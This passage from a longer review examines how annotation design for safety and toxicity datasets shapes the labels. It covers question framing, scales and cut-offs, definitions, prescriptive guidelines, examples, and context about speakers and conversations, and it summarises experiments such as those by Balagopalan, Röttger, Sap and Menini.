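The researchers also tested each item separately. Verdicts differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals but 3.5% of the comments. A test at the usual 5% level can flag up to 5% of items by chance, so the result for comments doesn't show that any particular comment was affected. With only 20 labels per group, a shift of a few points in one comment would be almost impossible to detect, so the evidence for comments comes from the average over all 2,000.

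Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because people who saw the rule knew more about the situation. They told a third group the purpose of the judgment, for instance whether a comment was "respectful", but still asked only about features. The gap remained, and the share of comments with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. It made no significant difference whether people were asked for the verdict before or after the features, or whether they were asked if an item complied with the rule or if it violated it. The last result contrasts with the old survey finding about forbidding and not allowing, though that check covered only part of the data.

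The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could count against someone. Wrongly calling a comment a violation could harm the person who wrote it, while wrongly calling it obscene only misdescribes the comment. The feature group may also have produced more violations because they gave three answers about each item, and one careless "yes" was enough to make it a violation. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being a mistaken "yes", about 14% of harmless items would become violations. One finding that counts against this second explanation is that annotators who saw the rule marked 11 of the 12 features less often. But they marked features as reasons for a verdict they had already given, so anyone who had found no violation had little reason to mark any.

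The groups were also not strictly randomly assigned. The researchers released the tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in successive batches and barred anyone who had done one version from doing another. They report that the gap persisted after they controlled for demographics, but they had demographic data for only some workers.

The choice of question also affected models. Classifiers trained on feature labels predicted people's verdicts about the rule less accurately than classifiers trained on those verdicts (rule labels), and wrongly flagged more items. For comments, switching a small language model from feature labels to rule labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model and keeping the feature labels improved it by 2.1%. The results for comments varied considerably between training runs, and some accuracy differences were not significant in every test. Across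 the settings, using feature labels hurt performance about as much as corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding at least half the data.

This is compatible with Kern and colleagues' finding that matching the training and test layouts brought no benefit. They changed only how the question appeared, which moved labels in several directions, while Balagopalan and colleagues changed the question itself, which moved nearly all the labels in one direction. A classifier trained on consistently stricter labels will be too strict when tested against lenient ones.

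Whether that strictness is an error depends on what the labels are for. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct verdict as correct because the systems they have in mind are supposed to reproduce human judgments about rules. A company that wants its rule applied literally, without leniency, might prefer to ask annotators about features. The problem arises when a company collects one kind of label and uses it as the other. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that this is standard practice, but say companies disclose too little about their labelling to show how common it is.

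### Answer options and the cut-off

Most safety labels eventually become a "yes" or "no", so someone has to decide how much harm is enough for a "yes". Annotators each make that decision privately when they answer a yes/no question, but if they rate harm on a scale, the researcher makes it afterwards by choosing a cut-off.

Suppose ten annotators have settled opinions about the chilli reply. On a scale from 0 to 100, they would rate its harm at 5, 15, 25, 35, 40, 40, 45, 55, 65 and 80. On a yes/no question, they would say yes to anything they rate above 30, since 30 already seems like some harm. On a five-point scale, each point covers a fifth of the range, so 3 begins at 40 and 4 at 60. If they see a list of harms to tick, with "illegal activity" above "physical injury", three of the seven who would say yes to "physical injury" if asked directly would tick only "illegal activity".

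| Answer format | Counts as harmful if the annotator | Annotators out of ten | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Says yes | 7 | Harmful |
| 0–100 scale | Gives 50 or more | 3 | Not harmful |
| Five-point scale | Gives 3 or more | 6 | Harmful |
| Five-point scale | Gives 4 or more | 2 | Not harmful |
| Select all that apply | Ticks "physical injury" | 4 | No physical injury |

The annotators' opinions of the reply stayed the same in this example. Its numbers are invented, but the choices behind them are ordinary. A scale at least lets a researcher try several cut-offs and report how the result changes, whereas a yes/no answer doesn't record how close the annotator was to giving the other answer.

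The examples at the ends of a scale can also change what its middle means. Annotators for *PluriHarms* rated prompts from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example for 0 and a request for help with child trafficking as the example for 100. Next to trafficking, a request for ways to get back at a food thief probably looks minor. If the top example had been a request for help picking a lock, the same prompt might have scored much higher. *PluriHarms* also found that people's ratings varied most for prompts written to have intermediate to fairly high levels of harm. A cut-off near the middle of the scale would therefore fall among the prompts that people disagree about most.

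The descriptions attached to the points on a scale can also affect which comments count as toxic. The toxicity scale in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) describes 2 as a mildly negative or dismissive tone and 4 as a clear offensive or derogatory implication, so a cut-off at 4 would leave many rude comments unflagged. The descriptions don't always become more severe as the numbers rise. Point 6 requires explicit discrimination or a severe verbal attack, while point 7 includes anything that many people would probably find offensive, which sounds milder. An annotator who reads the descriptions could reasonably give 7 to a comment that someone relying on the numbers would give 5.

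Scales can also fail to separate items when a high rating is too easy to earn. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a report on how platforms use surveys and other signals to rank posts, says that people asked to rate whether a post was "worth your time" on a five-point scale mostly answer 4 or 5. It also mentions that answers differ greatly between asking whether a post makes "you" angry and asking whether it would make "people" angry. Some safety projects ask both kinds of question. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) and *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), for example, had annotators rate the harm of AI-generated images on five-point scales, once from their own point of view and once from a more general one.

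Researchers agree less about which format is best. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reviews research showing that continuous scales and scales with a few fixed points tend to produce different ratings of the same items, though neither is consistently more reliable or valid. *Baby Bear* (2024) compared formats for rating the sentiment of product reviews. A single slider and a single scale with fixed points gave the most consistent ratings, and the slider was the most efficient overall. The results may differ for harm, because people disagree more about harm than about whether a customer liked a product.

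The evidence against "select all that apply" is stronger, though it comes mostly from surveys. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites research in which people pick the first plausible option and give the rest little thought. A separate yes/no question for each option makes them consider every one. The difference between layouts A and B in Kern and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern. More thorough answers can also mean more disagreement. In *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* (2024), annotators labelled how pieces of text relate to each other. Those who had to choose from a full list of options used a wider range of labels than those with a free choice, but agreed less often. A project that judges formats only by agreement might therefore choose one that makes annotators overlook options.

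A project that offers an "unsure" option also has to decide how to count those answers. *TIDE* discarded them and counted both "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1. If four annotators call the chilli reply toxic, three call it not toxic and three are unsure, discarding the unsure answers makes the reply toxic by four votes to three. If the project instead requires a majority of all ten, the reply is not toxic. Beck considers the value of a "don't know" option unclear, because it spares people from choosing a label that doesn't fit but also lets them avoid hard cases.

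Researchers who study disagreement between annotators often leave these choices out of their analysis. *Who and What?* (2026), which relates offensive-language labels to features of the text and characteristics of the annotators, lists the annotation setup among the influences it does not account for. It also cites survey research showing that people's answers differ systematically with the number of response options and their labels. If a study combines datasets with different answer formats, some apparent disagreement between groups of people may come from the difference in formats.

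## Definitions, rules and examples in the instructions

Two projects can ask the same question with the same answer options and still get different labels because their instructions differ. A definition changes the concept that annotators judge. The chilli-sandwich reply may count as harmful if "harm" includes short-lived pain, but probably doesn't if it means lasting injury. A rule such as "Flag any advice to put something in a person's food without telling them" determines the label, whatever the annotator thinks of the prank. An example gives annotators a reference point for severity, as the examples at the two ends of the *PluriHarms* scale did.

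### What a definition changes

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked 56 people about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. They randomly assigned participants to one of two surveys. One showed Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other gave no definition.

| Answer | With definition (25 people) | Without definition (31 people) |
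|---|---|---|
| Tweet is hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Twitter should ban it | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Average offensiveness, from 1 to 6 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Only the difference on banning was statistically significant. People without a definition called many tweets hate speech but would not have banned them. People with the definition gave different answers to the two questions in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that participants partly aligned their opinions with the definition. But the definition listed things that Twitter users may not do, so participants may simply have inferred that any tweet that met it was already against the rules. The offensiveness ratings fit this simpler explanation, since both groups rated the tweets about equally offensive.

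The definition did not reliably make people agree more. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for all three questions in both groups. Even the researchers, who knew the published definitions, had reached only 0.38 when they labelled tweets.

A larger experiment compared rival definitions, although of media bias rather than harm. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), 354 Americans rated news articles for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale. For each kind, participants received one of three definitions at random, in a short or long version, but the question stayed the same. When asked whether an article contained "linguistic bias", they gave an average rating of 3.77 if the definition concerned biased word choice, 3.40 if it concerned grammar that changes who seems responsible, and 2.97 if it concerned demeaning labels.

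The long versions added explanation and examples of the same concept, which had much less effect. They raised the average rating for linguistic bias from 3.24 to 3.50 and had no detectable effect on the other three kinds. The statistical tests treated each person's six ratings as independent, which overstates how certain the results are. The effect of concept on linguistic bias is large enough that it would still be detectable if each person's six ratings were counted as one. The effects on political bias and context bias, where concepts differed by only about 0.2 points, may not be detectable under that stricter count.

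Any two definitions also differ in wording, so part of the shift in labels could come from the wording rather than the concept. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They had three language models label the same texts under competing definitions and under paraphrases of a single definition. For hate speech, switching definitions changed 2.9% to 5.0% of labels, while paraphrasing changed 1.4% to 2.2%.

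Those figures look small because few of the comments were hateful under any definition. One model, Gemma 4 31B, labelled 0.3% of the 600 comments as hate speech under one definition (about 2 comments) and 2.8% under another (about 17). A project that used such labels to estimate prevalence could get a figure several times higher by choosing a different published definition, even though nearly all the individual labels would stay the same. Human annotators may be less sensitive than models to such changes. Wessel and colleagues found that switching concepts changed the ratings of the four models they tested more than it changed people's ratings in almost every comparison.

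The choice of definition also affects how accurate a classifier appears. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, had American crowd workers relabel posts using five terms, each with its own definition, and kept the examples in the instructions the same. They then tested classifiers trained on the posts' original labels against the new ones. One classifier, trained on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, was tested on comments from the same source. It matched 85% of the new labels when workers had used a definition of toxicity, but only 61% when they had used a definition of hate speech.

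### Rules in place of opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches to instructions. *Descriptive* annotation asks annotators for their own views and treats disagreement as information about what people believe. *Prescriptive* annotation asks them to apply one belief, set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying which posts different groups find hateful needs the descriptive approach, while a company training a filter to enforce its content policy needs the prescriptive one. Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset creators have chosen neither. The resulting labels mix an incomplete rule with annotators' own opinions, so they don't represent the policy or the public's views.

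Researchers randomly divided 60 crowd workers in the UK into three groups. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
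| Control | Same as prescriptive | Two-part definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators in the control group agreed with each other no more than those giving personal opinions, and both groups were split on mostly the same tweets. Asking about "criteria" and adding a short definition was therefore not enough to replace people's own views. The prescriptive group's prompt also asked for "objective judgments" and told annotators to disregard their feelings, which the control group's prompt did not. That request seems unlikely to explain a gap of 0.63 in kappa, but the experiment can't rule out that it contributed.

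A change in how labels were split between categories doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since the published figures imply that about 80% of labels fell into one category in all three groups. The size of the gap is less likely to carry over to other projects, because Röttger and colleagues used only tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and detailed guidelines make less difference where people already agree.

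The guidelines probably worked because they settled cases that a short definition leaves open. Length alone doesn't seem to be enough. Wessel and colleagues' long definitions left out edge cases, and alpha was only slightly higher with them than with the short ones (0.40 and 0.35). If harm is defined as "physical or psychological injury", annotators must still decide whether burning someone's mouth is an injury and whether a joke counts as advice. A rule about tampering with food settles both questions for this reply, though it may leave others open.

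Projects often discover such gaps only when annotators disagree. *ALTO* (2026), a dataset of online gender-based abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili, held meetings with its annotators after each of the first two batches and revised its guidelines. Annotators then relabelled the earlier items under the new version, which kept the dataset from mixing labels made under different rules.

### Practising until annotators agree

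Some researchers require annotators to reach a set level of agreement before the main labelling begins. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 240,000 tweets at random from a single day, in equal samples for eight languages and four English-speaking countries. They hired three annotators for each sample and told them to follow extensive guidelines strictly. Each annotator first labelled 100 practice posts as hateful, offensive or neutral. The team repeated this exercise until agreement, measured by alpha, reached 0.7. The annotators then labelled their 20,000 tweets.

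According to Ross and colleagues, Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable. A threshold of 0.7 meets only the looser standard. Stopping at the first round that reaches the threshold also makes agreement look somewhat better than it is, because alpha varies by chance from one set of 100 posts to the next.

In the main task, all three annotators gave the same label to 93.4% of tweets. The practice posts came from existing hate-speech datasets, but only about 0.7% of the tweets in the main samples were hateful, so most of the unanimous labels must have been for tweets that hardly anyone would object to. At least one annotator disagreed on the other 6.6%, about nine times the share of hateful tweets. Some of those disagreements were probably about whether a tweet was offensive or neutral, so the overall agreement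 rate is a poor measure of how well annotators agreed on hate speech.

### Why agreement doesn't show that a rule is right

If guidelines told annotators to flag every reply that mentions chilli, ten careful annotators would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and flag thousands of harmless recipes. Their agreement would show that they had understood the rule and applied it consistently, but not that the rule picks out harmful replies. Testing that takes evidence from outside the annotation task, such as whether people are injured when they follow the flagged advice. If the aim is only to enforce a policy, the test is whether the labels match what its writers intended.

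The increase in kappa from 0.20 to 0.78 is therefore an improvement only for someone who wants labels that follow those particular guidelines. For a survey of opinion it would be a loss, because the lower figure may accurately reflect how much people disagree. Röttger and colleagues make this point too. They don't call either approach superior, and they warn that choosing one belief to encode can disregard the views of minorities.

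Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discipline and Label* that instructions carry the values of whoever commissions the labels, often technology companies in rich countries, and that annotators, many of them in poorer countries, seldom have a way to challenge the instructions. If they are right, high agreement may show that annotators complied with a rule, not that they found it reasonable. Röttger and colleagues defend written rules by pointing out that outsiders can read them and object, which is much harder to do with an annotator's private standard.

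The labels would be easier to check if annotators recorded their reasons. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators don't usually record which guideline they relied on, and proposes storing this with each label. Two annotators might both flag the chilli reply, one for "physical injury" and the other for "tampering with food". An ordinary dataset would record only that they agreed, so if the company later dropped its rule on tampering, nobody could tell which labels to change.

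### Examples as reference points

Examples can affect ratings through *anchoring*, where something people see first pulls their later estimates towards it. Tversky and Kahneman introduced the term in 1974 to describe how uninformative starting numbers shifted people's numerical estimates. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) reports that later research found the effect in experts too, though it was weaker.

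In harm-rating instructions, an example can also convey information. If the instructions label a suggestion to hide the flatmate's cereal as "harmful", annotators can reasonably infer that the threshold is low and flag the chilli too, so the example works like a rule. An example of poisoning a well gives them almost no information about the threshold, since everyone would have flagged it anyway. But it may still change how serious the chilli seems, raising its rating through anchoring or lowering it through contrast.

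Safety projects use examples to give raters a common standard. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to deluded or distressed users, annotators could not start until they had opened every category in the scoring guide, each with an annotated example. They then practised on several more examples and saw the correct answers with written justifications. The study's model judge received three conversations that trained people had rated and was told to use them as "anchoring references". *Whose View of Safety?* began with a tutorial containing examples of explicit, violent and biased images. The tutorial was also meant to help raters decide whether they were comfortable continuing, so it may have influenced who provided ratings as well as how they rated.

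A definition can also serve as a reference point if it describes one end of a scale. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries. Half saw a note that defined "extremely offensive" in terms of profanity or rude, vulgar language intended to insult a target. The others relied on their own idea of the term. By the note's definition, a calm and polite argument that some ethnic group is subhuman might not qualify for the top rating, though many people would have given it that rating without the note.

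The clearest evidence that crowd workers pick up patterns from examples comes from tasks where they wrote test items rather than judging harm. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets for testing language understanding, for which workers wrote the items, mostly questions. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one dominant pattern, such as opening with "How long". The same patterns appeared in about 60% of the items that workers wrote. In two of the datasets, the dominant pattern was much less common when workers wrote items without seeing examples, which suggests that the overlap didn't arise simply because researchers and workers both chose the natural way to ask.

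These results apply to harm ratings only by analogy. Someone who has to invent a question can save effort by copying the form of an example, but an annotator rating harm chooses from fixed answers. Annotators may instead recognise harms that resemble the examples and overlook others. If every example of physical injury involves a weapon, some annotators may not think of chilli as a way to injure someone. Adding examples might not help if they are all alike. In some of Parmar and colleagues' datasets, the pattern was even more common in what workers wrote than in the instructions, and several of these datasets had relatively many examples.

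No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the severity of the examples in harm-rating instructions, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown. Wessel and colleagues' long definitions included extra examples and barely changed ratings, but those examples illustrated the same concept and did not differ systematically in severity.

In the closest recent experiment, *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 104 people rated the harm in short, deliberately ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before rating, 60 of them read about a related public dispute, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants, and talked to a chatbot about their own experience. They then received a first-person summary of what they had said, which they could consult while rating. Their average harm rating was 3.12 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.78 in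 the control group, and they called 17.3% of posts "clearly harmful", compared with 9.5%.

Unlike Röttger and colleagues' guidelines, this preparation lowered agreement, from an alpha of 0.11 to 0.07. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that a demand effect could explain the higher ratings. Their main evidence against this is the wider spread of answers, since a shared cue should have brought people's answers closer together. But if only some participants responded to the cue, their answers would have moved away from everyone else's, which would also have lowered agreement. The experiment also can't show whether the story alone had any effect, because everyone who read it also had the conversation and received the summary.

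## What annotators are told about the speaker and the conversation

Some projects tell annotators how to judge an item and also give them facts about it, such as who wrote it or what came before it. The chilli-sandwich reply looks milder if the annotator knows that the flatmates have been pranking each other for months, and much worse if the user has just mentioned that the thief is allergic to chilli. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues found in *Toxicity Detection* (2020) that annotators for most public datasets of toxic comments had seen each comment on its own.

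### A tweet's dialect and its author's race

The best-known experiment on telling annotators about the speaker is Sap and colleagues' study of "dialect priming" and "race priming". It began with a fault in hate-speech classifiers, which often flag harmless tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. A classifier trained on one widely used dataset labeled 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in the English typical of white Americans. Perspective, Google's toxicity filter, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although AAE speakers understand both sentences as harmless.

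Sap and colleagues suspected that the human labels were part of the problem. They took 1,351 tweets from two hate-speech datasets and collected five annotations per tweet in each of three versions of the task, with separate workers for each. The 110 workers in the control version saw only the tweet. The 143 in the dialect version also saw which dialect a piece of software had detected, and the 81 in the race version saw the author's likely race. Everyone said whether the tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could be considered offensive to anyone. These are the results for AAE tweets, with "maybe" counted as half a "yes" in the mean:

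| Question | Version | Yes | Maybe | No | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone? | Control | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 0.55 |
| | Dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 0.44 |
| | Race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to you? | Control | 26.9% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 0.33 |
| | Dialect | 23.2% | 12.8% | 64.0% | 0.30 |
| | Race | 18.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 0.25 |

Both notes significantly lowered ratings of "offensive to anyone", by about a fifth. Only the race note had a significant effect on "offensive to you", but the dialect note moved the average in the same direction. Sap and colleagues report no test of one note against the other, so these results don't establish that the race note works better.

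The fall in "offensive to anyone" is odd if one takes the question literally, because a reader who doesn't know the dialect could still take offence, whatever the annotator has learned about the author. Annotators probably took the question to be about people who understand the tweet, or whose offence would be reasonable.

### Why the notes lowered the ratings

One explanation is that workers had mistaken ordinary AAE for abuse, and the notes corrected the misreading. If so, both notes should lower ratings on both questions for tweets with expressions such as "his ass", but not for AAE tweets that really insult someone.

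Workers may instead have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. In that case, naming the author's race should have more effect than naming the dialect, and even real insults should get milder ratings. Ratings should also fall more for "offensive to you", where a "yes" reveals more about the worker's own attitudes.

The remaining possibility is that workers did what the instructions implied. Both notes came with an explanation that certain words are harmless in AAE or when Black people say them, and that it was "therefore" useful to know the dialect or identity before rating a tweet. The published instructions for the race version also include two example tweets by Black authors, both marked not toxic. If workers were following these hints, the explanation would lower ratings even without a note on each tweet, and a note without the explanation would have little effect.

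The results don't single out one of these accounts. The equal averages for "offensive to anyone" fit a corrected misreading and obedience to the instructions equally well, since both versions gave annotators nearly the same explanation. The race note had a larger effect on "offensive to you" than the other version did, which may reflect a wish not to seem prejudiced. However, that wish would be expected to lower "offensive to you" more than "offensive to anyone", and the race note lowered the first average by 0.08 and the second by 0.11, which are about the same size in relative terms.

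The explanation that workers followed the instructions seems the hardest to dismiss, because they received something close to a rule and their answers moved as it suggested. If the rule is true, following it could also have corrected misreadings, since people who apply it to the right words will make fewer mistakes. But the published averages would look much the same if workers had lowered their ratings for every tweet labeled AAE, including abusive ones. Showing workers the labels without the explanation would have helped to separate these possibilities, as would reporting results separately for harmless and abusive AAE tweets.

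The experiment has other limits. About 75% of the workers were white. Software trained on tweets' locations and census data assigned the dialect labels, so some were presumably wrong, and workers could mark them as wrong. The 81 workers in the race version averaged about 83 labels each, so a few unusually lenient people could have noticeably lowered the result.

### What annotators already believe

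Annotators often already have opinions about the kinds of speakers they are told about. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured some of these opinions and related them to ratings. In one study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.51, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). People with higher scores were only slightly more likely to call posts in African American English racist (0.09), and not detectably more likely to call them offensive.

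In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and this time the AAE posts could include swearing and slurs. Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. The gap in racism ratings was especially large for posts with a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. The 2019 experiment used different workers for each version, so political differences between the groups could have caused part of its effect. The published results don't break down the workers' politics by version.

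Black and white annotators, however, did not differ detectably in how offensive they found AAE posts in either study. This counts against the idea that annotators give high ratings because they don't know the dialect, since Black annotators should then have given lower ratings. But race is only a rough guide to who knows the dialect. The AAE posts in the first study also contained no vulgar words, so there was less to misread.

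Information about a speaker can also make judgments harsher. In an experiment with 1,884 Americans, Vargiu, Nai and Garzia (*Incivility Does Not Exist*) found that participants judged a political attack more uncivil when it came from a candidate described as more aggressive. The message itself usually matters more. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, 2025) showed 2,622 Germans and Americans invented social-media posts modelled on real hate speech. The type and severity of the message affected their evaluations more than contextual factors did.

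### Showing the earlier messages

Three experiments tested whether seeing the conversation changes annotators' judgments. Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of crowd workers, and also showed one group the previous comment and the discussion's title. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli had workers label 8,018 tweets with the preceding tweets in view. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the same 8,018 tweets without context. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues took 10,000 comments from news sites that annotators had already rated without context, and had five new annotators rate each one with the previous comment in view.

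| Experiment | Labels that changed | Direction when annotators saw the context |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 5.2% | Toxic share rose from 4.4% to 6.4% |
| Menini and colleagues | About 13% | Abusive share fell from 18% to 10% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 5.3% | Share of annotators objecting fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6% |

The increase on Wikipedia comes from only 13 changed labels, nine to toxic and four to non-toxic, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also had workers label two larger sets of 10,000 comments each. Workers labelled 0.6% of comments toxic in the set shown without context and 1.5% in the set shown with it. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, but the two sets contained different comments. Because workers tended to ignore longer context, the researchers also asked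 them whether the previous comment was more or less toxic than the one they were rating. That question may have made workers look harder for toxicity.

Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the Wikipedia study, although the two studies' figures go in opposite directions. Their two panels also worked at different times and on different platforms, so the context may not explain all of the changes.

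The contrast between Wikipedia and Twitter is probably due in part to the material. Many of the tweets contained profanity that wasn't meant to harm anyone. One read "I'm fucking hanging up now", which sounds aggressive alone but was a joking reply to someone who had just described an equally rude phone call. Workers who saw no context labelled tweets as abusive largely according to whether they contained profanity (a correlation of 0.77). The correlation fell to 0.39 when workers saw the context. On Wikipedia, so few comments looked toxic alone that context could not lower the number judged toxic by much, but it could reveal sarcasm. For example, "Great argument!" looks like a compliment unless the reader knows that it replies to a comment calling someone "inherently stupid".

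Menini and colleagues also report that longer context made tweets seem milder. Workers called 12% of tweets abusive when they saw one earlier tweet and 6% when they saw six or more. But tweets from long threads had looked less abusive even without context. Context reduced the number of abusive labels by 42% when there was one earlier tweet and by 56% when there were at least six (calculated from the published counts). The length of the context may therefore matter, but less than the drop from 12% to 6% suggests.

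The content of earlier messages also seems to matter. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, reanalysed the comments from Xenos and colleagues. Replies to toxic comments were 2.48 times as likely to be labelled toxic as replies to harmless ones when annotators saw only the reply, and 3.36 times as likely when they saw both comments. Seeing the first comment may have helped annotators understand the hostile replies, or their annoyance at it may have carried over to the reply.

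Context doesn't necessarily affect language models' judgments as it affects people's. In the ratings of every model Yue and Vance tested, the link between toxic comments and toxic replies was weaker when the model was given the earlier comment. A developer who replaces human annotators with a model therefore can't assume that adding the conversation will have the same effect.

Context can also change individual labels in both directions without changing the overall share of posts labeled toxic. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), American annotators rated posts about eight social groups, first alone and then with surrounding comments written by a language model. Context tended to change labels from non-toxic to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and from toxic to non-toxic for posts about the other five groups. Overall, annotators labeled 40% of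 posts toxic both with and without context. Some changes could have come from seeing a post a second time, because annotators always rated the version without context first.

### Written by a person or by an AI

Annotators in safety projects usually know that a chatbot wrote the reply they are rating. They might excuse the chilli suggestion because a chatbot has no grudge against the flatmate, or judge it more harshly because the same chatbot advises millions of people. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people rate the same text as more or less harmful when it is labelled as written by an AI rather than a human. Experiments on other judgments give mixed results.

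The largest effect was on ratings of bad arguments. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated how logical online comments were. Among the 415 who correctly identified the label they had seen, comments with faulty reasoning scored 3.35 on average with a human label, 2.48 with an AI label and 2.35 with no label. Sound comments scored about the same whatever the label. The human label seems to have raised the ratings of faulty comments, while the AI label changed them little. Judging whether an argument is logical is different from judging whether a text is harmful, but if labels affect both judgments similarly, an AI label would matter mainly in comparison with a human one.

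A label can also raise people's ratings of AI-written text. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that people rated the overall quality of AI-written advice higher when it was labelled as an expert's than when it had no label (d = 0.47). In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, by contrast, nearly everyone believed the AI label, but it did not significantly affect how much political messages changed their views. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and this shift differed by only about one point between the AI and human labels.

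Annotators' beliefs about the author can still matter when a text has no label. In the experiment on political messages, 39% of people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Some annotators may therefore judge a text as human writing while others judge the same text as AI writing.

People's judgment of a text can also influence who they think wrote it. In *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed less with answers to moral and everyday scenarios when they believed an AI had written them. But participants guessed the source themselves, so they may have attributed the answers they disliked to an AI.

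Research on wrongdoing mostly measures how people judge an act or a person, not a text. Brake, Lee and Friedman (2026), in *Not All Authors Are Equal*, found that people thought entering a contest with a poem copied from ChatGPT was about as wrong as entering with one copied from a friend. *For Me or Against Me?* cites earlier research in which people were less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a human. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that readers learn less about a sender's moral character from an AI-assisted message. An AI label on an insult might therefore make the sender look less bad without making the insult hurt the recipient any less. Answers to a question such as "Is this acceptable?" would mix judgments of the sender with judgments of the harm.

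### Bias or correction

Pavlopoulos and colleagues call labels "wrong" if they change once annotators see the context. That is too quick, because annotators can also make mistakes with the context in front of them. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, went through the 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed in the experiment by Menini and colleagues. Of these changes, 81% were from toxic to non-toxic. One of the researchers sorted all of them by cause:

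| Reason for the change | Share of changed labels |
|---|---|
| Annotators needed the context to judge the tweet | 55% |
| The label without context was wrong anyway | 21% |
| The tweet was unclear either way, so the choice was arbitrary | 14% |
| The label with context was wrong, perhaps because the context misled annotators | 10% |

By this count, context corrected the label in just over half the cases and may have introduced an error in one in ten. The categories depend on one researcher's interpretation of each tweet, and some of the decisions are debatable. For example, the researcher judged a tweet calling a man "a disgusting excuse for a human" to be toxic whatever came before it, and so treated the milder label as a mistake. But the preceding tweets accused a president of sexual assault, and some readers would consider the insult fair comment.

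There is no similar breakdown for the notes about dialect and race. Researchers could produce one by having AAE speakers label the same tweets without any note. If the notes moved other workers' labels on individual tweets towards the AAE speakers' labels, that would be good evidence that the notes correct mistakes. Suvarna and colleagues use a similar standard for posts about social groups, treating the ratings of each group's own members as correct. Other annotators disagreed with those members on 27.5% of posts. They more often saw harm that members did not, but for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw. A general note encouraging leniency towards minorities could therefore make labels more accurate for one group and less accurate for another. The pattern may differ for dialect, because those posts were about the groups and not necessarily written by their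 members.

A correct label can be unsuitable for training if the annotator had information that the model won't have. A filter that classifies one tweet at a time can't learn when "I'm hanging up" is a joke if the labels depend on the rest of the thread. This problem is harder to solve for race. To use the race note as annotators did, a filter would have to predict each author's race and treat identical sentences differently based on that prediction.

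## Content warnings and the stated purpose of the work

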